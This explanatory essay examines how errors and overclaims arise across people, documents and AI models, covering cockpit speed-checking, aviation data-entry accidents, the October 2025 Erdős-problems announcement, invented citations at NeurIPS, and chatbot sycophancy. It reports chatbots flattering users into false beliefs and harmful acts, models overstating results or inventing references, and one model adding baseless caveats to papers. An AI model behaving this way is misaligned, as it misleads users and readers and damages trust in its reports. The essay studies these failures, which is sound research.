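# Responsibility for errors in human–AI reasoning systems

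## What is a human–AI reasoning system, and what counts as its error?

A human–AI reasoning system is a set of people, AI models, documents and procedures that together produce a conclusion. A doctor who discusses a diagnosis with a chatbot is part of one. So is a research group that uses language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) to search the literature and draft a paper, or a company where one model writes a report, another condenses it and a manager signs the result. We can choose to study such a system as one unit, which is useful when its conclusion is wrong but there is no good answer to who got it wrong, because every participant did something fairly reasonable with the material they had.

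Safety theories at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident could not explain how trained operators had become so confused about the state of their own plant. In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating operators and equipment as a single "joint cognitive system". *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) applies this idea to AI, for example to an airline pilot flying with an AI co-pilot, and keeps the human in the leading role.

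The more detailed tools come from distributed cognition, which studies thinking as a process spread over people, tools and records. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the approach in the 1990s. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, base it on two principles. The first is that researchers should draw the boundary of what they study around the parts that work together on a task, wherever they are. The second is that researchers should count handling objects and exchanging written and spoken information as cognitive events, alongside what happens in people's brains. Thinking can then spread across the members of a group, between a mind and the materials around it, and over time, so that the product of an earlier step changes a later one. Spread over time matters most for errors, because an early mistake can sit in a document for weeks before anyone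 relies on it.

### How a cockpit "remembers"

The standard example comes from Hutchins's 1995 paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, which describes how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, works out and keeps track of its landing speeds. The account is somewhat stylised and follows an airline's operations manual, but Hutchins had also watched crews from the cockpit on more than 100 flights.

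A wing shaped for fast flight gives too little lift at low speed. As the plane slows, the crew extends in stages the slats and flaps, which are panels on the front and back edges of the wing. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, below which the plane comes too close to a stall, an abrupt loss of lift. Extending everything early would avoid that danger but put heavy air loads on the panels, so the timing has to be fairly exact. The right speeds also depend on the plane's weight, so the crew needs a new set for every landing.

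About 25 to 30 minutes before touchdown, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's gross weight from a gauge on the centre panel. Say it shows 121,600 lb. The pilot turns to the 122,000 lb card in a booklet that usually has one card for every 2,000 lb. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. The pilot props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot moves small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. When the needle nears a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next setting and the other pilot moves the lever. On final approach, both pilots check the markers on their own dial against the other dial and the card.

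Now suppose the pilot turns to the 112,000 lb card by mistake. Each card shows a weight and its speeds together, so, as Hutchins points out, choosing the right weight guarantees the right speeds. For the same reason, this mistake makes all the speeds wrong, in this case too low for the plane. The numbers read aloud and both dials match the card, and the final cross-check passes.

The crew would catch the mistake if they instead compared the weight on the card with the weight on the gauge, which sits a few inches above the card's usual place. A pilot might also notice that the speeds look low for so heavy a plane. If one pilot swaps two digits while setting a marker, however, the two dials disagree and the cross-check exposes the slip at once. If the gauge itself is wrong, the card and gauge agree, and the pilots have little to go on except their sense of what is normal. Whether the crew catches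 an error therefore depends heavily on which two things they compare, and making the wrong comparison more carefully does not help.

Neither pilot's memory explains the outcome, because a pilot with a perfect memory would still recall the wrong speeds from the wrong card, and a forgetful pilot with the right card can land safely. Hutchins rejects the description of the markers as memory aids. They let a pilot judge whether a needle is close to a marker instead of recalling a number, but they don't improve the pilot's own memory. The remembering belongs to the whole arrangement of gauge, booklet, dials, spoken numbers and people.

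An accident similar to the wrong-card case happened in Melbourne on 20 March 2009, when Emirates flight EK407, an Airbus A340 with 275 people aboard, struck its tail and overran the end of the runway during take-off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the accident to a wrong weight in the electronic flight bag, the computer crews use to calculate take-off settings. The first officer had typed 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, most likely by hitting the 2 key beside the 3, according to passages of the report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The first officer then copied the figure onto the flight plan and handed the computer to the captain to check.

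A later procedure called for reading the weight aloud, but this did not catch the error. According to the findings listed by the Aviation Safety Network, the first officer called out 362.9, the correct weight, although the paper had 262.9 on it, and then changed the digit on the paper, believing it was a copying mistake. The correction removed the visible sign of the error and left the faulty take-off settings in use. The ATSB's *Data entry error and tailstrike involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZR, Sydney Airport* records that after a data-entry error and tail strike on a Boeing 737 in 2014, Qantas added a check that the weight in the flight computer matched the final load sheet. This is the same kind of check as comparing the card against the gauge.

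### A chatbot, a draft and a reader

The same analysis applies to a person using a chatbot. It covers where each piece of information is held, what changes at each handoff (where one participant's output becomes another's input), and which pieces of information anyone compares.

Suppose a charity runs a course for people who sleep badly. Forty people finish it, and 26 of them tick a box saying they sleep better. A project worker pastes the results into a chatbot, which answers that most participants reported better sleep. In their notes, the worker shortens this to "participants slept better". A week later, the worker pastes the notes into a new conversation and asks for a paragraph for a grant application. The paragraph states that the course improves sleep, and a funder reads it.

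The survey file contains the count and the wording of the question, and anyone who opens it can see that there was no comparison group. The second conversation contains only the notes, so the chatbot cannot recover the 26 and the 40. The funder has only the paragraph. The first handoff dropped the numbers, the second dropped the word "reported", and the last turned a remark about some participants into a general effect of the course. Nobody compares the paragraph with the survey. The worker compares it with the notes, which it matches well enough, and the funder finds it plausible given a general idea of what such courses do.

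The application case is worse than the cockpit case in one respect, because the sentence no longer comes with the information it was based on. The speed card shows the weight next to the speeds, so either pilot can redo the check at any moment.

A similar error appears in papers written by AI research agents, which are models that run experiments and write up the results. For *Beyond fabrication* (2026), human annotators tried to trace the numbers in such papers back to the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported claims, 47 contained a real value from the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic. The annotators could not find the numbers in the other six anywhere in the files. The samples were not representative, but after reweighting, values from the wrong source still accounted for 81% of unsupported claims. A checker who only searched the files for each number would have passed all 47.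 It is more useful to check the number and its description together against the record of that particular experiment.

*From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) concludes that researchers should study the person and the language model together, even though the model lacks goals and intentions of its own. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise shifts the focus from how wrong the models are to which errors their users miss. That shift seems right in the charity's case, because the chatbot's final paragraph stayed fairly close to its input, and a test of that answer alone would have found little wrong.

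### Overclaims, factual errors and lies

The charity's sentence is an overclaim, a claim stated more strongly, broadly or confidently than the evidence available to the system supports. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) writes a claim as Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*), where *h* is the underlying hypothesis, *s* the strength of the assertion (possible, supported, demonstrated), *b* the boundary within which it should hold, such as a population or a test setting, and *m* its modal status, roughly whether the speaker presents it as a possibility or as a fact. Claims about the same matter can then be ordered by strength, and to overclaim is to assert *C*₂ when the evidence supports only a weaker *C*₁. Li calls the slide from *C*₁ to *C*₂ "claim drift".

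For the charity, *C*₁ is that 26 of 40 participants in this course said they slept better. *C*₂ drops the boundary and makes a stronger claim. Li would also have the writer say which stronger claim remains unjustified, in this case that the course caused the improvement.

In the definition, "available to the system" means held by any of its parts. The survey therefore counts as available, even though the second conversation did not contain it and the funder never saw it. This means a participant can pass on an overclaim in good faith.

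A factual error such as "36 of 40" conflicts with the facts, but an overclaim may turn out to be true. Even if a proper trial next year shows that the course improves sleep, the sentence would still have gone beyond the evidence when someone wrote it. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measure overstatement in machine-learning papers and observe that overstated claims are "rarely outright false". They use language models to score each claim from 0 to 1 instead of sorting claims into true and false. When two human experts rated a sample of 30 claims, their ratings agreed with the scores substantially but far from perfectly (0.62 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

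*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions for an AI judge, which use separate labels for "overstated" (the results support only a weaker or narrower version of a claim) and "contradicted". The instructions also include the useful rule that a passage that only repeats the authors' own judgment is not evidence for that judgment.

A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. An overclaim requires neither that belief nor that intent, and the project worker believed everything they claimed.

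The difference also appears in practice. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 178 real requests from scientists to nine AI models and used three other AI model runs as judges to tag what went wrong. Overclaiming was the most common tag, applied in 31.4% of assessments. Fabricated results, findings that the model never computed, had a separate tag that was not among the five most common, so most overclaiming occurred without fabrication. The exact rate is uncertain because at least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%. The researchers also work for the company whose users sent the requests, which is another reason to treat the rate with caution.

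### Three senses of "responsible"

Calling something the system's error does not settle who is responsible for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Three senses are enough for errors of reasoning.

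Causal responsibility means having contributed to the error. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Many parties can pass this test at once, and passing it does not imply fault. Role responsibility means having the job, fixed in advance, of preventing or catching the error. Accountability means having to answer for the error afterwards, through blame, explanation, payment or repair. It includes both legal liability and moral accountability. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as described in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), phrases such distinctions as everyday questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something about it, and who is answerable?

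The answers can differ. In the charity's case, the worker's notes and the chatbot's rewording caused the overclaim. A data officer was supposed to check applications against the survey files but was on leave that week. The charity, as a legal body, has to explain itself to the funder and perhaps return the money.

Without the data officer, the error would still have causes and someone would still have to answer for it, but catching it would have been nobody's job. *What's my role?* (2024) lists a task that nobody assigns as one way role responsibility fails. It also fails when two parties each have the task, or when nobody tells the person who has it.

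Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have duties or owe anyone compensation, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. On that view, an inquiry into accountability cannot end with the AI system, however much it contributed to the error. Philosophers have long disagreed about collective responsibility, including whether such an inquiry can end with a group itself, rather than its individual members.

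### Do such systems think?

One might object that a cockpit does not remember or reason, because only people (and perhaps some animals and machines) think. Olle Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* shows that distributed cognition combines claims of very different strength. A fairly modest claim is that a ship's navigation team processes information, in that its members create, change and pass on representations. A bolder claim is that one person's thinking sometimes includes things outside the skull. The boldest is that the team itself is a kind of agent. Hutchins sounds committed to this last claim, since he credits a navigation team with perception, memory and even confirmation bias, a tendency he also explored by simulating groups whose members communicate.

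Blomberg doubts that the modest claims lead to the boldest. One proposal is to draw the boundary of a mind where dense information exchange between parts narrows to a thin channel. The navigation team does badly on this test because the sailors who sight the landmarks report to the chart table over a telephone line, which puts a thin channel in the middle of the supposed mind.

Robert Rupert, another critic, argues that marks on a chart are conventional signs that prompt thoughts in individuals' heads, and that adding a group mind explains nothing more. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa would call what the team does computation and keep the word "cognition" for brains. Ronald Giere accepts "distributed cognition" as a technical term for a system that produces knowledge, but denies that such a system believes or remembers anything.

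These are serious objections to a theory of the mind, but they don't refute the weaker claim that the study of errors needs, which is that some errors cannot be explained by looking at one participant alone. A critic who explains the navigation team by what its members do and how they communicate is already looking at more than one member. Similarly, an explanation of the wrong landing speeds has to mention the card, the gauge and the comparison that neither pilot made, whether or not we call the whole system a mind. Blomberg concedes that in practical research, where the aim is to understand a particular workplace and its technology, following representations through the system "seems unproblematic".

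The weaker claim covers some errors but not others. If the chatbot had been given the survey and had still written "36 of 40", the mistake would have originated with the model alone. EK407 is a mixed case. One wrong keystroke explains the figure of 262.9 tonnes, but not why no one caught it during the copying, the captain's check or the reading aloud.

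## How does a claim become stronger than anyone's evidence for it?

The charity's claim about sleep became stronger in three small steps, none of which would have looked like an exaggeration to whoever took it. Many overclaims develop this way, becoming slightly stronger at each handoff. At least four mechanisms can cause this, often in combination.

### What goes wrong at a handoff

The simplest way is for someone to drop a qualifier. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example. A clinical trial found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B, summarizing this result, described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary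 omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing.

A claim can also become stronger than its evidence when a reader takes a label in a sense its author did not intend. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's mathematical problems. He marks a problem "open" when he knows of no paper that solves it, but mathematicians normally use the word for a problem that nobody has solved. On Christmas morning 2025, a Cambridge undergraduate named Kevin Barreto announced on the site that a language model had solved Problem 333, which to the best of his knowledge was the first Erdős problem an AI had resolved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that this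 was the second time Barreto had made this mistake.

People also take polish as a sign that a claim has been checked. A complete reference with a working link suggests that the writer has looked the paper up. One reference in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, had five authors, a plausible title and a valid preprint number, but the number belongs to a paper with a different title and different authors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) rates such references as very hard to detect, because a reviewer who clicks the link finds a real paper and may not check further.

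Another reference in the same batch of accepted papers named its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", which was too crude to fool anyone who read the reference list with any attention. The paper's authors probably trusted their software and the reviewers trusted the authors, each assuming that someone else had verified the list. In the 2025 case Lacey v. State Farm, lawyers at one firm similarly relied on another firm's citations.

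Dropping a qualifier or misreading a label changes what a claim asserts. People who wrongly trust a claim because it is well written or because someone else checked it don't change its wording, but they miss a chance to compare it with the evidence.

### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

In October 2025, a correct statement about ten Erdős problems became a false one within about a week. This happened in public, so we can follow the change post by post.

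The claim began with Bloom's label "open", which was true in Bloom's sense but left out who had searched for a solution and how hard. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that in practice the label meant, roughly, that at least one professional had looked online for a published solution and failed to find it. Sawhney knew this from experience. As a graduate student, he spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem before he found an old paper that solved it under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Regular users of the site could therefore know how weak the label was, but a stranger who saw only the word "open" could not.

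*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) recounts that one evening that October, Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Problem 339 because it looked too easy to be unsolved. His first query, which included a screenshot of the problem's page, returned a paper with the solution. He and Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from academia to work for OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open, and they located published solutions to ten. Some were well hidden. The solution to Problem 1043 is in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work is in an earlier paper in German. Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and easy to verify by hand, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. At this point the claim was that ten papers solved ten problems Bloom had marked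 open, and it matched the evidence.

Around 11 October, the OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports this post and the ones that followed. Bubeck's post was true, and it explained the joking use of "solved". But someone retelling it could easily drop the quotation marks and the explanation, leaving the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problem itself.

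Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Eleven was slightly too high, since Sawhney and Sellke later reported ten partial results and one corrected misprint. The main claim was accurate, but it now relied on the words "listed as" to convey that the solutions already existed. Readers could understand this if they knew how Bloom's list operates or remembered Bubeck's remark about literature search. Bubeck wrote "found solutions", which The Decoder calls ambiguous, because one can find a solution in a library or by working it out. Sawhney, Sellke and Bubeck all knew the solutions came from the literature, and any of them could have noticed the ambiguity and added "in published papers".

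Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades". GPT-5 had found the solutions in the sense that it located ten existing ones. The problems had been listed as open, but the announcement called them "previously unsolved", which was false of all ten. Someone who takes "open" in its usual mathematical sense could easily make the same mistake. "Open for decades" was also wrong for at least Problem 1043, which Erdős and two co-authors published in 1958 and which was solved about three years later.

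No later result could have made this overclaim true, because the system already contained the evidence against it. The ten papers that showed GPT-5's skill at searching also showed that the problems had been solved. Weil and the OpenAI staff who amplified the post could have discovered this by asking Sellke for any one of the solutions and checking its date.

Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he was unaware of (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). He was well placed to see the error because he had chosen the label, but he had no part in the announcement and could only correct it afterwards. The post came down, and staff who had spread it apologised. Bubeck explained that "solved" had been tongue-in-cheek, but Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, did not believe that people had merely misunderstood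 Bubeck. The defence seems fair for the joke about Problem 339 but weaker for "found solutions", which had no such explanation attached.

Reports of the correction also introduced errors. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but it had supplied the references. The Decoder quoted Bloom as saying "misinterpretation" instead of "misrepresentation", which shifts the blame from the post's writer to its readers.

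AI systems have since solved famous open problems. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The October episode is evidence about how people come to make a claim, but very little evidence about what AI can do.

It is less clear what would have prevented the misreading. By early December 2025, Bloom had a disclaimer on the site that "open" reflects the owner's current belief and that a solution may exist in the literature, but Barreto announced the solution to Problem 333 less than three weeks later. A label that includes its own limits may work better, because people who repeat the label are more likely to repeat the limits too. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the 68 problems in its test for AI systems as open "as of August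 2026". Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have also posted failed literature searches on the problem pages, so that readers can see who has searched and what tools they used. Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* that even a correct "open for 50 years" can mislead, since quite possibly nobody seriously tried to solve the problem.

### How often do summaries go beyond their source?

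We need many handoffs of the same kind to measure how often claims become stronger. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, and collected 4,900 summaries. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves.

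Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, between 65 and 80 of its summaries did, depending on the prompt, and for LLaMA 3.3 70B it was between 76 and 93. The Claude models ranged from 19 to 40. Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less with that instruction. Setting the models to produce less random text cut the odds by 76%.

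These numbers measure how often a summary goes beyond its source, which is the right thing to measure at a handoff, but not how often it misleads anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changing "was" to "is" as generalising, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. Some of the broader claims are surely true. The models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier.

A follow-up study suggests that a claim can become broader even when its wording doesn't change. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. The participants and models rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". When a conclusion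 had no quantifier, as in "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", laypeople read it more broadly than most scientists did and found it more credible. The two models gave even higher ratings, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. A scientist can therefore mean a sentence narrowly and have a reader take it more broadly.

Research papers also show signs of lost caution. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began to use language models, while assertive language stayed level. Models that remove hedges would produce this pattern, but other changes in the field over the same years might also produce it.

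The newest models can also weaken claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* tested how 12 models rewrote 77 paragraphs from computer science papers older than ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra added qualifications with no basis in the text to almost every paragraph that analysed results, and it retracted 7.9% of the original claims. No model added such qualifications when asked only to polish, which is what a worker is requesting when they ask a chatbot to tidy some notes for a grant application. So whether a claim gets stronger or weaker at a handoff depends on the model and the request.

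These added caveats can make writing look more careful without informing the reader. Two annotators checked 60 of them, from three models, against the full papers and agreed that 36 told a careful reader nothing new. Yet when another model cut the qualifications from the rewrites, AI reviewers scored them an average of 0.82 points lower out of 10, though part of the drop may reflect lost content. GPT-6 Astra had seen only the paragraph when it added its caveats, whereas we tend to assume that a writer who adds a caveat has consulted the evidence. A later AI check may miss the opposite fault, overstatement. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research into policy briefs, models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported.

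### References to papers that do not exist

A reference implies that a source exists and that someone has consulted it. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, ran its checking tool on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports at least 100 invented references. Ansari traces them to 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these papers. The number of invented references has already grown in the retelling. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) has "100+" in the headline and "hundreds" in the text.

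Ansari sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors. The study's main conclusion is that every reference combined several kinds of error, which supposedly explains how they got past reviewers. This finding is weaker than it sounds because Ansari worked alone and assigned every reference a second category as part of the method.

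One invented reference had already appeared in an early version of a different paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari thinks that a language model learned the reference from that version during training and reproduced it. This is a guess, because a person could also have copied it from the old reference list. Either way, correcting the first paper did not remove the error from the second.

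GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, since another conference, ICLR, has hired it to check submissions. But academics with no product to sell have found the same problem elsewhere. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three major conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) used cautious manual checks and confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all of them recent. The SIGCSE conference had the most, rising from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

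Reviewers and authors were both responsible for catching these references, so each group could easily rely on the other. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that reviewers had instructions in 2025 to flag them. ACL, the main society for language-processing research, regards accuracy as the fundamental responsibility of authors and has decided to reject affected papers without full review. The NeurIPS board also argues that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked only for a formatted entry. That is a fair point about the findings, but it does not help a reader who wants to look up the source.

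### Would people have exaggerated anyway?

The Erdős episode was largely a case of ordinary human exaggeration. GPT-5's references were good, and people wrote every post that made the claim stronger.

People also overclaim without AI. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 54% had generalised conclusions before any model was used. In the check of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, two PhD students judged 58 claims from papers written before ChatGPT, most of which the model had retracted. They agreed that at least 20 went beyond the papers' own results or conflicted with them. This sample is weak evidence of how common overclaims are, but it shows that computer scientists could make them without AI.

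The best evidence that models themselves add generalisations comes from a comparison on the same texts. Expert writers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had summarised the 100 medical articles in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Their summaries were not significantly more likely to generalise than the articles. The odds that a summary generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models as for these experts. The study shows that the models it tested were less careful than experts writing for other experts, but a university press office with a result to promote might do much worse than those experts.

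Invented references are harder to attribute to human habit. Authors have always made citation mistakes, but inventing a complete and plausible entry for a paper that never existed takes a person some effort and a model almost none. The timing of the confirmed cases also suggests that models are the source.

AI can also separate a result from its source. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had been curious about for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. No one had exaggerated anything, but the two experienced researchers wrongly believed the correct proof was new. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years before, with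 exactly the same proof of GPT-5's half. A colleague who had read Alon's paper might well have mentioned it the first time, whereas GPT-5 Pro named it only in a fresh attempt afterwards.

In the Erdős episode, the use of AI also made the word "found" ambiguous. If Sawhney had used Google, few people would have read "found solutions" as a report of new proofs. But GPT-5 could plausibly either look up a proof or write one, so readers had to know which it had done. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can strengthen a claim even before the claim leaves the first conversation.

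Finally, AI reduces the work of producing claims, while checking them still takes an expert's time. NeurIPS submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. Lauren Williams, one of eleven mathematicians who challenged AI systems with unpublished problems in February 2026, told Howlett that a model will offer a solution 90% of the time and sound confident about it. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no human has read or will read. A machine-checked proof can settle whether such an argument is valid, but it would not have prevented Barreto's mistake over Problem 333, where the false claim was that no human had solved the problem before.

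## How can one person and a chatbot reason their way into a false belief?

A claim can also grow stronger within the conversation where it started. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, another user, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) points out that both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them but carried on. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of this kind.

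These conversations are reinforcing loops. The user states an idea, the chatbot supports it, the user restates it with more confidence, and the chatbot supports the stronger version. Each reply feels like independent evidence, but neither side has added any. A small calculation suggests that careful, healthy people are also at risk.

### What ten supportive replies are worth

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. For each new piece of evidence, we ask how much more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false, and we multiply the odds that the belief is true by that ratio.

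In an illustrative example, a user thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. The chatbot has a 60% chance of giving a supportive reply if the idea is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so each supportive reply multiplies the odds by 1.5. One such reply raises the user's confidence to 60%. Ten in a row multiply the odds by about 58 and raise it to 98%.

That is the right answer if each reply reflects a fresh and impartial look at the evidence. Suppose instead that the user thinks each reply has a 50% chance of being automatic agreement. A supportive reply then has a probability of 0.8 if the idea is true (half of 1 plus half of 0.6) and 0.7 if it is false. The ratio drops to 8/7, but ten replies still move the belief to about 79%. If all ten were automatic, they gave no evidence and the belief should have stayed at 50%, so even the user's large allowance for flattery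 was too small.

A slightly different suspicion works much better. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that this particular chatbot agrees with everything, and otherwise trusts it. An impartial chatbot would give ten supportive replies out of ten less than 1% of the time, even if the idea were true. After ten such replies, the user should conclude that the chatbot almost certainly agrees with everything, and their belief in the idea should hardly move from 50%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the user treats constant agreement as evidence about the idea or about the chatbot.

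### Why chatbots agree so much

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the second model learns that preference, and training the chatbot on its scores can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this process.

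Good evidence supports the first step. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar preference among people using a chatbot themselves. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with several sets of instructions. When simulated users kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model stayed accurate 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 59.6% of the time with no special instructions. Yet participants who discussed policy questions or drafted emails with the more accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying.

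Two recent papers complicate the idea that training on human approval makes models sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, and that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training. Sycophancy was largely in place after the models had learned from large amounts of text and then from example answers, before developers used any preference data. Training on preferences often changed it little.

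These results come from open models, and commercial chatbots may differ. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. So a late change to a model can make it more flattering, whatever the earlier stages contributed.

### A simulated user who reasons correctly

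Chandra and colleagues built a simulation to test whether sycophancy alone could lead a rational person to a confident false belief. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as "vaccines are safe," and starts out 50% confident that it is. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds.

In each round, the user first states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, so a user who is 70% sure of a view states it 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two headlines, which represent pieces of evidence, and reports one. As in the example of the ten replies, each headline supports vaccine safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are not. Finally, the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

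An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two headlines, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply gives whichever report, true or false, would most increase the user's belief in the opinion they just stated. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, π, from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

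The first simulated user assumed the chatbot was impartial. When that was true, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became more common as π rose, with a statistically significant increase already at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all conversations ended in one. A user who happens to voice a doubt about vaccines early on gets support for it, becomes more likely to voice it again, and gets more support, even though the chatbot isn't designed to convince anyone that vaccines are dangerous.

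Made-up evidence can mislead without any flattery, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every level of π above 0, so the extra spirals came from fitting the evidence to the user's opinion.

This user is "ideal" only in a limited sense, because they reason correctly from a false assumption about their source. The two remedies the researchers tested are therefore more interesting than the basic result.

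The first remedy prevents the chatbot from saying anything false. Suppose there are two true headlines, one reporting that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reporting a child's severe allergic reaction. A chatbot that says only true things can still mention the allergic reaction whenever the user voices a doubt about vaccines. This restriction made spirals less common, but they still became more common as π increased.

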